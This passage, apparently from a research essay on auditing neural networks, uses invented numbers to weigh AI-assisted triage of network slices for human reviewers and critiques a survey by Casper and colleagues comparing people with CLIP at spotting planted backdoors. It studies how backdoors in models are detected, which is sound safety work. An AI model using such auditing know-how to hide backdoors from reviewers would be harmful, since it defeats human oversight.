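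An AI system could inspect every slice first and pass on only the suspicious ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it passes on 90 per cent of the faulty slices and 20 per cent of the sound ones. The human reviewer then looks at about 21 slices instead of 100. If her rates stay the same, she raises 1.4 true flags and 1.0 false ones. But if she trusts the system too much and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the sound slices it passes on, she raises 5.9 false flags, more than she did without help.

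There is little direct evidence on how well an AI system would recognise these faults. Casper and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and people did better. CLIP dates from 2021 and is far weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence against using a current one. A fair test would give the same networks to people, to a current AI system, and to people working with that system, and would include some networks with no planted fault. Every question in Casper and colleagues' survey was about a planted backdoor, so the survey could not measure how often people report a fault in a network that has none.
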